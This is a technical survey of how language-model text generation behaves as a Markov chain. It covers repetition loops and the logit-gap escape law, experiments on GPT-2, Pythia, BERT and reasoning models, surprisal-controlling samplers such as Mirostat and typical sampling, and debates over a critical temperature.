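The logit gap limits how fast runs can leave a set of windows. Suppose that, at each window in the set, every token that leads out of the set has a logit at least Δ below the top logit. At temperature T, each such token then has a probability of at most exp(−Δ/T). There are at most V of these tokens, so the chance of leaving in one step is at most V × exp(−Δ/T).

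*Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this form for a different chain of texts. Each step hides the token at a random position and draws a replacement from a masked model such as BERT, which fills in a missing word from the words on both sides. The text's length stays fixed and any part of it can change, so the measured times below do not carry over to left-to-right generation.

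They ran 30 such chains on BERT for 10,000 steps each at temperature 1 and found 17 traps, stretches in which the meaning of the text hardly drifted. The traps lasted 150 to 4,950 steps and averaged 671. Only four satisfied the conditions of the theorem. In the other 13, at least one token was not the model's top choice for its position, but the surrounding tokens still kept the meaning from drifting much.

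The longest trap was a string of 15 full stops, with a smallest gap of 7.46. BERT has about 30,000 tokens, so the bound on the chance of leaving is about 18, which sets no limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound is loose because it assumes every competing token is as likely as the strongest one. The model gave the full stop a probability of at least 0.997 at each position, so each step had at most about a 1 in 333 chance of changing the text.

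The opposite theorem, for fast mixing, is also far from what happens in practice. Sana and colleagues prove that the starting text quickly stops mattering if tokens influence one another weakly enough. They estimate that BERT meets this condition only above a temperature of 10. They also ran pairs of chains with RoBERTa, a similar model, starting each pair from unrelated passages and matching their random choices as closely as possible. The pairs began to reach identical texts within 10,000 steps at temperatures of about 1.5 to 2.

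A chain can also enter and leave the same kind of text repeatedly. Sana and colleagues started 50 BERT chains from sentences about health, sport, science, food and technology, and had a classifier score the text on nine topics every 200 steps. The politics score rose above one ninth in 46 chains, but the average final score exceeded one ninth only for the chains that began with food. The highest of some fifty readings can easily exceed one ninth, so the 46 chains are weak evidence for a political basin. The final scores do show that chains don't get permanently stuck in political text.

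### When the assumptions fail

Language models have a token that marks the end of a text, and the software normally stops when the model writes it. The end can be modeled as an absorbing state, which the chain never leaves. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Locally Typical Sampling* that one long run then no longer reveals the statistics of the whole process. If every text eventually ends, the only stationary distribution puts all the probability on "finished". The quasi-stationary distribution is more informative. If C in the example above is the end token, two thirds is the share of A among texts still in progress. If the software ignores the end token and keeps generating, as Meister and colleagues assume in the rest of their paper, the model can start a new document, and the theorem of Zekri and colleagues applies again.

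A random process may never end, even if it could end at every step. Let p(t) be the probability that a text ends at step t, given that it has lasted until then. Meister and colleagues prove that the text ends with probability one exactly when some p(t) equals one or the sum of all the p(t) is infinite. In their example p(t) is 1/2^(t+1), which adds up to one half, and about 58% of runs never end. Under plain sampling, a model with a bounded window ends its text with probability one. It has finitely many possible windows, each with a probability of ending above zero, so p(t) never falls below the smallest of these and the sum is infinite. In a tight loop, however, the probability of ending may be so small that the text would not end in any practical run.

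Top-k and nucleus sampling set some probabilities to zero, which can break the proof that there is one recurrent class. The two-token model at temperature 1 shows what can then happen under nucleus sampling:

- With a cutoff of 0.95, the sampler keeps both tokens after A and after B, and the long-run share of A is still two thirds.
- With a cutoff of 0.85, it keeps only A after A, but both tokens after B. Every run ends in an endless string of A's.
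- With a cutoff of 0.75, it keeps only the repeated token in both cases. The run repeats whichever token the prompt ended with, and there is no longer a unique stationary distribution.

Greedy decoding makes the chain a deterministic map. There are finitely many windows, so one must eventually recur. The same window always leads to the same next token, so the text repeats from then on. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) studies models that learn from text published by earlier models, and counts the possible loops in small cases. With two tokens and a window of three, there are 19, and greedy decoding must end in one of them.

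The argument does not explain the loops people see, because a loop could be astronomically long. A map chosen at random on 10^4814 states would typically run for about 10^2407 steps before repeating a state. When greedy text falls into a loop within a few hundred tokens, the cause must be something the network learned.

Most runs stop before the window is full. Farid notes that a chain on growing contexts never returns to an earlier state, so results about stationary distributions do not apply directly. One can still ask whether, and for how long, the most recent text stays within some set. The theorem assumes that a full window drops one token at a time, but when a conversation outgrows the window, the software may instead refuse the text or replace its early part with a summary.

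### Isn't every computer a Markov chain?

Any program with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, so it is also a finite Markov chain, or a deterministic map if it uses no random numbers. The *Remarks* post makes this comparison itself. A window of 32,768 tokens, which the largest version of GPT-4 had at the time, holds about 64 kilobytes of information, as much as the memory of a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982. The computer's stationary distribution would not be a useful explanation of a game running on it. The objection is right that we learn nothing about language by calling a language model a Markov chain. The entries of the transition matrix contain what the model has learned, and the general theorems use only the size of those entries and whether they are zero.

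One exact consequence of the Markov description is that two runs with the same window have the same probabilities for everything that follows, even if their earlier text differs. A fact from earlier text can affect what follows only if it still appears in the window in some form. For example, a model with a window of 2,048 tokens cannot reliably write exactly 5,000 zeros and then stop unless it also writes down a running count.

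A language model is also unusually easy to study as a Markov chain. An experimenter can put it in any state by pasting in a text, return to that state repeatedly, and read the probability of every next token. For the window of zeros, one pass of the network gives the probability of leaving, without sampling. For a larger set of texts, the experimenter can start many runs from the same window and count how many have left the set after each number of tokens.

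The Markov property holds for whole windows but usually fails for groups of windows. Suppose each stretch of a story is labeled by whether its sailor is polite or rude. The chance that a polite sailor turns rude may depend on how long the sailor has been polite, which the label does not record. A two-state chain like the one with A and B is a good approximation only if runs settle within each group much faster than they move between groups. An experimenter can test this by comparing sailors who have just become polite with sailors who have been polite for 500 tokens. If both turn rude at the same rate, the two-state description passes. If the rate falls with time, the label "polite" covers states that differ in how easily a run leaves them.

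## Why does generated text get stuck in repetition, and when does it get out?

Greedy decoding with a fixed window must end in a loop, but the counting argument behind this does not explain why loops often start within a few hundred tokens. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a model about the size of GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia articles and had it continue a passage about a lunar crater. After one new sentence, it wrote the same statement about the crater's location again and again. Only about 0.02% of sentences in the articles repeat the one before, so the model was not imitating its training data.

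Repetition loops are the best-studied attractor-like behaviour of generated text. They are easy to detect, and because the text inside a loop is predictable, researchers can compute the chance of leaving it without sampling.

### Each copy makes the next more likely

Xu and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. They repeated each one 100 times and recorded the probability the model gave to every token in every copy. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect.

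With repetition, the probability of real sentences, which were more probable to begin with, rose faster than that of random strings. Greedy decoding produces highly probable sentences, so it tends to generate the ones whose probability increases most when repeated. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model has learned a shortcut, so that once the text contains "I love oranges", the words "I love" are enough to make it copy "oranges". Researchers usually attribute such copying to induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it.

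The 2022 model was trained only on Wikipedia, but newer models show the same effect. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) gave eleven models passages repeated up to 200 times. The models had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and included versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma from 2024 and 2025. After 200 copies, the typical odds in favour of the next repeated token ranged from about 400 to 1 in Llama-3.2-3B to about 66 million to 1 in Gemma-2-9B.

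### The chance of leaving in one cycle

Farid derives the chance of leaving a loop from the softmax alone. Suppose a model has started to repeat a phrase of k tokens. As long as it continues, the logits at each step are fixed numbers, which the network can compute in a single pass. At step i of the phrase, let Δ(y) be the gap between the logit of the repeated token and that of another token y. The softmax then gives the probability of staying in the loop at that step as

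p(i) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−Δ(y)/T)),

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. The probability r of leaving during one cycle is one minus the product of the k values of p(i). At low temperature, the competitors with the smallest gap contribute almost the whole sum, so

r ≈ m × exp(−Δ/T),

where Δ is now the smallest gap anywhere in the cycle and m is the number of exits, the competing tokens that have this gap.

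With a gap of 5 and one exit, a run leaves the loop about once in 150 cycles at temperature 1 and about once in 22,000 cycles at temperature 0.5, because halving the temperature squares the probability of leaving.

In physics, a system in contact with a heat source is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T), which is called the Boltzmann distribution. The softmax is the same formula with minus the logit as the energy, so the logit gap corresponds to the ridge between two wells, and temperature corresponds to the shaking. A marble reaches the top of the ridge through many small pushes, so its escape rate also depends on the shape of the ridge. A sampler leaves a loop in a single draw, and its escape rate depends on the number of exits as well as the logit gap and temperature.

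The expression with the product is exact at every temperature, and the shorter one is its low-temperature limit. Both hold for any network with a softmax, trained or not, so neither determines how large the gaps are in real models.

### A well that gets deeper

Each copy makes the next more likely, so the gap grows while the run is in the loop. If r is the chance of leaving during a given cycle, the probability of never leaving is the product of 1 − r over all cycles. This product is above zero exactly when the sum of the r values is finite, much like the condition under which a text may never end. Farid works out what this implies for three ways the gap could grow with the cycle number c.

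| Growth of the gap | Gap in cycle c | Outcome of an endless run |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Δ₁ + b(c − 1) | May stay forever at any temperature |
| Logarithmic | Δ₁ + g ln c | May stay forever if T is below g, and leaves with certainty otherwise |
| Saturating | Levels off at a ceiling Δ∞ | Leaves with certainty at any temperature, after a wait that grows like exp(Δ∞/T) |

If the gap grows linearly, the chance of leaving shrinks by a constant factor each cycle, so the sum of these chances over all cycles is finite at any temperature. If the gap grows logarithmically, the chance of leaving in cycle c is proportional to c^(−g/T). When g is 1, this chance falls like 1/c² at temperature 0.5, which has a finite sum, and like 1/c at temperature 1, which has an infinite sum. If the gap levels off, the chance of leaving never drops below some fixed positive value, so a run that lasts long enough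 will leave.

In a model with a fixed context window, only the saturating case can hold forever, because once copies of the phrase fill the window, the same k windows recur in turn and the gap stops changing. Linear or logarithmic growth could still describe the first part of a loop, and most runs end before the window is full.

### How hot does a finite run need to be?

A real run has room for only some number N of cycles. If the gap has settled at Δ and the chance of leaving per cycle is small, the probability of staying for all N cycles is about exp(−N × m × exp(−Δ/T)). Setting this to one half gives the temperature at which half of the runs get out in time:

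T_half = Δ / ln(mN/ln 2).

With a gap of 5 and one exit, the temperature at which half of runs have left the loop (T_half) is about 1.01 for 100 cycles, 0.69 for 1,000 and 0.35 for a million. At a temperature of 0.69, only about 7% of runs would leave in the first 100 cycles. No single temperature separates loops that hold from loops that break, because T_half depends on the length of the run, though only logarithmically.

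Assuming one exit makes the estimate of T_half too high, because at these temperatures many tokens with larger gaps also contribute to the chance of leaving. Farid found that the estimate exceeded the full calculation from all the logits by a median of 37% in GPT-2 and 39% in Pythia-160M. If the example were off by 37%, the temperature for 100 cycles would be about 0.73 instead of 1.01. The estimate still ranked loops well, with correlations of about 0.9.

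### Loops in GPT-2 and Pythia

Farid's experiments used GPT-2 small and Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same data. Each model continued 40 short sentence openings for 320 tokens under greedy decoding. A run counted as a loop if it ended with the same stretch of up to 64 tokens three times in a row. In GPT-2 and in Pythia-160M, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop, typically with a period of 22 or 23 tokens, about the length of a sentence.

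To check the escape law, Farid computed each loop's chance of leaving at 30 temperatures from the stored logits. The law predicts that the logarithm of this chance, plotted against 1/T, is a straight line whose slope is minus the gap. The fitted slope differed from the measured gap by a median of 6.9% for 22 GPT-2 loops and 5.7% for 21 Pythia loops. Farid left out loops whose chance of leaving stayed above 1% at every temperature tried. Because the law follows from the softmax used in the computation, the agreement shows that the low-temperature formula is accurate at the temperatures tested, but it does not test a hypothesis about language models. Farid also sampled 128 continuations in each of several settings, and the share still looping matched the calculation within sampling error.

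In GPT-2, the median gap grew from 0.36 in a loop's second cycle to 2.33 by the sixth and 3.63 by the twentieth. A saturating curve fitted this growth best in 21 of 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of 37 Pythia loops, with median ceilings of 4.2 and 3.6 respectively. A logarithmic or linear curve fitted the rest better, but 320 tokens hold only about fourteen cycles of typical length, which is too few to distinguish slow growth from a ceiling in every case.

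Farid also found that the hidden states help explain the saturation. With each cycle, the final hidden state returned closer to its earlier values. In GPT-2, the median distance between corresponding states fell from 0.51 of their typical length in the first cycle to 0.013 in the twelfth. The logits are a linear function of the final hidden state, so they settle too.

The temperature needed to get out fell as the run got longer, as the formula predicts. For GPT-2, the median T_half was 0.67 for a single cycle and 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. Farid extrapolated the values for the longest runs by assuming that the last measured cycle would recur. Farid's fit of the formula to these medians was accurate to within 0.009 for GPT-2 and 0.019 for Pythia-160M, but the fitted constants can't be taken literally. For Pythia, the fit implies more than six million exits per cycle, while even the longest loop,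 with 46 tokens, has only about 2.3 million.

A reduced model describes each loop by its initial gap, ceiling and speed of approach, all taken from the loop's greedy run. It also uses the number of exit attempts per cycle, which Farid fitted to the data and which is the same for all loops of a given language model. For runs of 4 to 256 cycles, the reduced model's T_half differed from the full calculation by a median of 9% to 25%. For a single cycle it was off by 30% to 50%. The escape law and the three cases in the table are theorems, but the saturating curve and these numbers are fits to a few dozen loops.

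Larger models were harder to free from loops. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-1B, the median ceiling of the gap rose from 3.0 to 4.8, and T_half for 16 cycles rose from 0.43 to 0.64. Greedy decoding fell into loops about as often at every size, on 33 to 37 of the 40 openings. A billion parameters is small by 2026 standards, GPT-2 dates from 2019, and none of these models was trained as a chat assistant, so the trend may not hold for current systems. Raising the temperature ends loops but eventually makes the text incoherent, and controllers that adjusted it automatically did no better than the best fixed setting.

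### When the sampler closes the exit

When the probability of the repeated token reaches the cutoff, nucleus sampling excludes every other token, so the text cannot leave the loop at that step. Chen and Wang call such a step locked, and they call a loop locked when all its steps are. Farid uses the word less strictly, requiring only some chance of never leaving the loop.

They computed how often this happens from the logits of their eleven models. With a cutoff of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the test passages, depending on the model, were locked throughout the last ten copies measured. None were locked under plain sampling. Lowering the temperature before applying the cutoff makes locking easier. At a temperature of 0.7, a probability of 0.823 is enough to lock a step with a cutoff of 0.9. Some software, such as llama.cpp, applies the cutoff before the temperature by default, so raising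 the temperature does nothing for a locked step, because only one token is left.

Exact locks are not the main reason that loops last, at least in some models. Chen and Wang had Qwen3-4B write 360 structured outputs, such as tables, lists and JSON records, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With the model's recommended settings, which include a temperature of 0.6 and a cutoff, 59 outputs looped until the limit. Without the cutoff, 53 did. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the cutoff reduced the number from 54 to 40. In a short run, a tiny chance of leaving a loop has almost the same effect as no chance, as the formula for T_half implies.

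Many programs also apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A penalty with a maximum only raises the probability at which a step locks. For example, subtracting 3 from the repeated token's logit moves the threshold from 0.9 to at most 0.9945. After 200 copies, the typical repeated token was above that level in all eleven models. A penalty that keeps growing with the number of copies guarantees an exit, as long as tokens that have not yet appeared keep some minimum probability.

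DRY, a repetition penalty common in software for running models on personal computers, grows exponentially with the length of the repeated stretch. To protect formatting, it restarts its count at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, so the penalty stays small in JSON and short lists, where loops are most common. Chen and Wang took test sentences that had locked without DRY and inserted a colon after every few tokens. Under DRY, 61% stayed locked with six tokens between colons, but only 0.2% did with eight. Adding a penalty that depends on the number of copies and isn't reset by punctuation reduced the loops that ran to the limit from 150 to 0 in 1,800 structured outputs from five models.

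### Traces inside the network

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics*, looked for signs of a loop inside the network, mainly in models that take both images and text. They induced most of the loops with altered images and prompts that attackers could use to waste computing time. They then compared what each layer added to the hidden states at positions one repeat apart. Their measure singled out layers 0 to 3 for runaway loops and layers 9 to 18 for normal answers. Answers that repeated something for a good reason looked like normal ones.

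The signal appears early in the model's layers, not early in generation, since the comparison uses outputs that already contain the repetition. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the signal helps cause the loop. In prompts that always produced loops, they replaced the selected parts of the first layer's hidden states with values from a matching normal prompt, and the share of looping runs fell to 20%. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen parts reduced it to 60%. All the reported rates are multiples of 20%, as they would be with only five prompts. In the reverse test, adding the difference between looping and normal hidden states to normal runs broke the output but caused no loops, so these parts contribute to a loop but aren't enough to start one.

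Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) report in *Circular Reasoning* that when models write out long chains of reasoning, the text repeats itself in meaning before it repeats word for word, which gives an early sign of a loop. They trace the start of these loops to points where the reasoning reaches an impasse.

### Why reasoning models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if the same string of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. Every reasoning model looped at low temperature. Under greedy decoding, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and a version with 32 billion looped in 37%. For OpenThinker3-1.5B, the rate was 51% on the hardest problems and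 13% on the easiest.

This is consistent with Farid's finding that loops are more persistent in larger models, because how often a run enters a loop is separate from how long it stays there. The clearest evidence on how often models enter loops comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while QwQ-32B, which generated its training text, looped in only 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in learning.

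One such error makes the student too cautious. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. If the student cannot tell the right step from four others at all, its best guess is to give each of the five a probability of 0.14. Restating the fact is then the most likely choice, so the student always does it under greedy decoding. Pipis and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a small network trained to find paths through a maze-like graph with five branches. Under greedy decoding, the network kept returning to the start and found the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for a random guess. With shorter, easier branches, the loops almost disappeared.

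A student can also loop when all the options are equally good. In a second version of the task, the network should have chosen among the five branches with equal probability. Instead, it gave the same one or two branches a slightly higher probability on each return, so greedy decoding kept trying the same wrong branches. Once a loop has started, self-reinforcement makes it harder to leave. When Pipis and colleagues replaced one in 1,000 training examples with a loop, the probability of going back to the start rose toward one the longer a run had looped.

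Raising the temperature reduced looping in all these cases, but it did not correct what the student had learned. In the first task at temperature 1, a network also trained on some wrong branches wrote responses 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. Pipis and colleagues later retrained these small networks to fix a software error, and the main conclusions held. The evidence connecting these results to real models is weaker, since it consists of the distillation gap and a few example responses.

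None of these experiments covers the strongest commercial models of 2026. Measuring the gap requires the logits of all tokens, which companies with closed models generally do not release. Loops are still a practical problem for smaller open models. According to *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), the second half of a long output often turns into repeated phrases.

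Reasoning models can also get stuck without repeating themselves exactly. Farid tested the small model Qwen3-0.6B on 18 grade-school mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.2. On 13 of them, it used up its 1,024 tokens while returning to the same step with small changes in wording. None of the 18 responses ended in an exact loop. The escape law does not apply to such runs because the wording changes on each pass, so the logits are not fixed in advance. To measure how long a model stays stuck in this way, a researcher would first have to decide when two differently worded passages count as the same step.

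## Can entropy and surprisal be regulated while text is generated?

A program that samples text has the probability of each token it draws, so it can compute surprisal during generation without deciding when two passages count as the same. This makes surprisal an obvious quantity to regulate, though the right target value is less obvious.

In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) had GPT-2 small continue a paragraph about the mathematicians Claude Shannon and Alan Turing. Under nucleus sampling with a cutoff of 0.4, one text soon repeated a single sentence about a cipher and averaged 1.5 bits of surprisal per token. (A bit is the surprisal of a fair coin flip, or 0.69 nats.) Without a cutoff, the text was close to nonsense and averaged 6.3 bits. The original human continuation averaged 5.3 bits.

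The averages also drift. In texts of 900 tokens, surprisal kept falling when the cutoff was strict, as one would expect if each copy of a phrase makes the next more likely. Basu and colleagues call this the boredom trap. When the cutoff was loose, surprisal kept rising, which they call the confusion trap. Surprisal in the human text settled at a steady level.

Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely, at 10.8 nats for GPT-2's vocabulary. Farid found that it reaches 10.3 nats at a temperature of 2. Farid also scored 200 human passages with a separate model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The median was 2.9 nats per token, and 90% of the passages were below 3.5. These figures describe averages over about 200 tokens, and single tokens vary far more. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) argues that cutoffs systematically exclude tokens that human writers choose.

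### Mirostat

Mirostat is a feedback controller for surprisal. The user sets a target τ and a learning rate η, and the program keeps a threshold μ, which starts at 2τ. Each token takes four steps:

1. Drop every token whose surprisal is above μ, and rescale the other probabilities to add up to one.
2. Draw a token.
3. Subtract τ from the surprisal of that token to get the error.
4. Subtract η times the error from μ.

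Suppose the target is 3 bits and the learning rate 0.1. The threshold starts at 6 bits, which admits tokens with a probability of at least 1/64. If the program draws a token with a surprisal of 4.2 bits, the error is 1.2 and the new threshold is 6 − 0.1 × 1.2 = 5.88 bits. The next token needs a probability of at least about 1/59. A token with a surprisal below 3 bits would have raised the threshold.

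The method works because the threshold adds up all past errors. After n tokens, the average surprisal differs from the target by (2τ − μ)/(ηn). With η = 0.1, if the threshold has moved by 4 bits after 1,000 tokens, the average is off by only 0.04 bits. The control fails if the threshold has to keep moving. Basu and colleagues found that Mirostat could not reach targets above about 5 bits with GPT-2, because plain sampling averages about 5 bits and removing unlikely tokens only lowers the average. They also found that computing the error from the average surprisal of the whole text so far worked worse, probably because the latest tokens barely change a long average.

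Mirostat's feedback also changes what happens in a loop. Suppose the repeated token has reached a probability of 0.99 and no other token has more than 0.001. Nucleus sampling with a cutoff of 0.9 would choose only the repeated token for as long as these probabilities last. Mirostat with a threshold of 6 bits would do the same at first, but each repeated token has a surprisal of only 0.014 bits, so the threshold rises by 0.3 bits per token. After 14 tokens it is high enough to include the most likely alternatives. From then on, the chance of leaving the loop is at most about 1% per token, as under plain sampling. Mirostat can restore alternatives that truncation has removed, but it cannot make them more likely than they are under the model.

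Basu and colleagues showed 43 participants nine continuations of the Shannon paragraph. Those with an average surprisal of 3 bits received the best ratings for fluency, coherence and quality, and more than half of the raters thought a human had written them. Nucleus-sampled texts with the same surprisal received similar ratings, so surprisal seems to have mattered more than the sampling method. The human continuation had a much higher average, 5.3 bits, and described Shannon and Turing meeting in a cafeteria. Mirostat's text at 5 bits wandered from code-breaking to the crystal structure of amber glass. Average surprisal therefore doesn't show whether the unexpected parts of a text are informative or mistaken.

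Basu and colleagues presented Mirostat as needing no tuning, but *p-less Sampling* (2025) argues that its target surprisal and learning rate depend on the task and the model. We would expect the target to depend on the model because Mirostat computes surprisal from the probabilities of the model that writes the text. A model with more confident predictions may average less than 3 bits under plain sampling. With a target of 3, the threshold would then rise until Mirostat excluded no tokens.

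### A target that moves

Locally typical sampling, introduced by Meister and colleagues, uses the entropy of the current step as the target for surprisal. It keeps the tokens whose surprisal is closest to that entropy until their probabilities add up to a set amount, then draws from them. Suppose one token has probability 0.4 and sixty others have 0.01 each. The entropy is 3.1 nats. The likeliest token has a surprisal of 0.9 and the others have 4.6, which is closer to the entropy. If the set amount is 0.5, the sampler keeps fifty of the sixty unlikely tokens and drops the likeliest one. Nucleus sampling with the same cutoff would keep the likeliest token and ten others.

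This rule is based on information theory. For a wide class of random processes, almost every long sequence has an average surprisal close to the process's entropy per step. These sequences form the typical set, and the most likely sequence is often not in it, just as 100 flips of a coin biased toward tails almost never come up all tails. Plain sampling already produces typical sequences, but a language model's typical sequences are often poor text. Meister and colleagues therefore apply the condition to each token separately, citing research suggesting that people spread information evenly over their words, which is efficient and limits misunderstanding. In story writing and summarization, their method produced text of competitive quality that repeated itself less than text from top-k and nucleus sampling, and about as often as human text.

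Locally typical sampling favors tokens whose surprisal is close to the entropy of the current distribution, but in a repetition loop the entropy collapses along with the surprisal. When the repeated token has a probability of 0.99, its surprisal is very close to the entropy, so a sampler with a probability mass threshold of 0.95 keeps only that token. The method may make loops rarer, but it can also make them impossible to leave, just as nucleus sampling does. Mirostat's target surprisal is fixed, so the same situation produces a large error.

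### Newer samplers and their tests

Eta-sampling also adjusts to entropy. According to *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025), it drops tokens whose probability is below the smaller of ε and √ε × exp(−H), where H is the entropy. With ε = 0.0009, the cutoff stays at 0.0009 until the entropy passes about 3.5 nats and then falls, so more tokens remain when many are plausible.

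Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2025), in *Top-H Decoding*, limit the entropy directly. Their sampler, Top-H, adds tokens in order of probability and stops before the entropy of the kept set exceeds 40% of the original entropy. For three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, it keeps only the top one at temperatures of both 1 and 2. The limit can thus cancel much of the randomness added by a higher temperature, which may explain why the method tolerates high temperatures. With Llama-3.1-8B on open-ended requests, judged by GPT-4o, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduced the win rate of nucleus sampling by 34% and that of Top-H by 4%.

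One of Top-H's baselines was min-p, which drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. The history of min-p is a reason for caution about such comparisons. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the evidence that min-p gives better and more varied text. The original study had left out a third of its human ratings, those for plain temperature sampling. Of twelve comparisons between min-p and other samplers at the setting meant to give varied text, only one showed a significant advantage for min-p after correction for multiple tests. In the paper's own large sweep on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, min-p did about as well as the other samplers when all got the same amount of tuning. In a later human study, min-p had an advantage mainly in settings where every sampler scored below its best. Much of Top-H's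 reported gain likewise appears at high temperatures.

Other recent methods use entropy to decide where to explore. *Entropy-Tree* (2026) and *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) generate several continuations where the next token is uncertain. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) accounts for the entropy of the steps that would follow each candidate token. Entropy-Tree improved accuracy and calibration in its developers' tests, but it needs the model's logits and attention scores, which some commercial services do not provide.

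### Is there a critical temperature?

These methods all try to keep text between repetition and noise. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima argue in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) that the boundary between the two is a phase transition, like a magnet's loss of magnetism above a certain temperature. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia in the 2024 version and concentrate on Pythia-160M in the 2026 revision.

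Nakaishi and colleagues replaced each word of the generated texts with its part of speech and measured how strongly a proper noun at one position predicts another proper noun later in the text. At a temperature of 0.4, the correlation levelled off above zero, as it would in repeating text. At 1.6, it decayed quickly. At 1, it fell as a power of the distance, roughly distance^−0.2, and similar slow decay is well known in human text. The sum of the correlations kept growing with text length below a temperature of about 1 and levelled off above it. Models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and models of five other languages behaved similarly, while Pythia at the very start of training showed no transition. They conclude that natural language lies near a critical point.

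The claim about infinitely long texts conflicts with the Markov chain theorem. With a fixed window and plain sampling, a model has a single long-run distribution at any temperature above zero, so correlations must eventually die away. The measured transition can therefore hold only up to some length, or in a limit where the window grows too. The finding that the model fits human text best at a temperature of about 1 is weak evidence, because the model is trained to predict human text at a temperature of 1.

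Other studies find changes at different temperatures. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) reports an abrupt loss of periodic text near 0.8 in two models. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) finds changes near 0.02 and 0.5, but describes the second as more of a gradual crossover. The change near 0.5 also occurs in a simple model that draws each word independently, according to its overall frequency. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) reports one critical temperature for models of different sizes. These studies measure different quantities, so their temperatures need not agree, but the variety makes it hard to speak of one transition.

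*Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) uses an artificial language to show that power laws can also arise without a critical point. A branching tree of rules generates each text, and the exact next-token probabilities are known, so no trained network is involved. Correlations followed a power law at every temperature tested, and the exponent changed smoothly with temperature. In a simplified version with two symbols, the correlation shrinks by a factor q for each step along the tree. Doubling the distance between two tokens in the text adds about two steps, so the information that one token carries about the other falls by the same factor, q⁴, at each doubling, which gives a power law. Kühn and Rosenow do not rule out a transition in real models. Their fixed tree has nothing like the copying that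 sustains repetition loops, so it could hardly show the repetitive phase.

### The window for coherent text

Farid measured which temperatures produce usable text, without assuming a phase transition. GPT-2 and Pythia-160M each generated 120 texts of 200 tokens at each of twelve temperatures. A text counted as repetitive if it ended in a loop or reused more four-token sequences than 95% of human passages. It counted as incoherent if its surprisal under Qwen2.5-0.5B was higher than that of 90% of human passages. The remaining texts counted as coherent.

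The share of coherent texts peaked at a temperature of 0.8, with 82% for GPT-2 and 71% for Pythia-160M, and was below 25% at both 0.6 and 0.9. For two of GPT-2's 40 prompts, no temperature avoided both failures. Larger models had a wider window, with Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B writing mostly coherent text from 0.7 to 0.9. These tests measure repetition and surprise, not meaning, but by them most of Pythia-160M's texts at a temperature of 1 were incoherent, although Nakaishi and colleagues find that the model's part-of-speech statistics are closest to those of human language at that temperature.

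Farid also tried other temperatures on the 18 GSM8K problems where Qwen3-0.6B had often kept returning to the same step when it wrote out its reasoning at 0.2. The model solved 5 of them at 0.2, 10 at 0.4, 11 at 0.6 (the temperature its developer recommends), and 4 each at 1.0 and 1.3. With so few problems, the difference between 5 and 11 could be chance (p = 0.09). When the model answered without the long reasoning, its accuracy was between 42% and 48% at every temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, so the lower edge of the window appeared only in long texts.

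### Three controllers for loops

Farid built three controllers for GPT-2. When the first detects a loop, it uses the escape law to choose a temperature high enough to leave within about one cycle, then restores the original temperature. At a base temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of texts ending in a loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of all texts were still repetitive. The rollback controller deletes the looping passage, forbids its first token at that position and samples again. At a temperature of 0.5, it removed every exact loop, but 91% of the texts were still repetitive.

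The third controller adjusts the temperature after every token by

0.05 × (R − 0.02) − 0.01 × max(0, I − 3),

where R is the share of four-token sequences in the last 32 tokens that had already occurred, and I is the average surprisal of those tokens in nats. If R is 0.22 and I is 2, the temperature rises by 0.01. If nothing repeats and I is 5, it falls by 0.021. This controller settled near the middle of the coherent window from any starting temperature, which saves a search for the right value. Its share of coherent texts ranged from 21% to 83%, so it did not improve on the 82% of the best fixed temperature.

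Farid's explanation is that the text already written keeps the model in a loop, while the controllers act on the noise. A higher temperature can make the model stop repeating a sentence it has written five times, but the five copies stay in the context window. When the temperature drops again, they still raise the probability of the same words. A repetition penalty removed both loops and repetition, but it made 73% of the texts incoherent.

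This explanation fits the rollback result less well, because that controller deletes the copies. But the text before the loop and the low temperature remain, and together they may lead the model into a different repetition. Farid proposes intervening in the model's state instead, by editing the stored results for earlier tokens or adding a steering vector to the hidden states.

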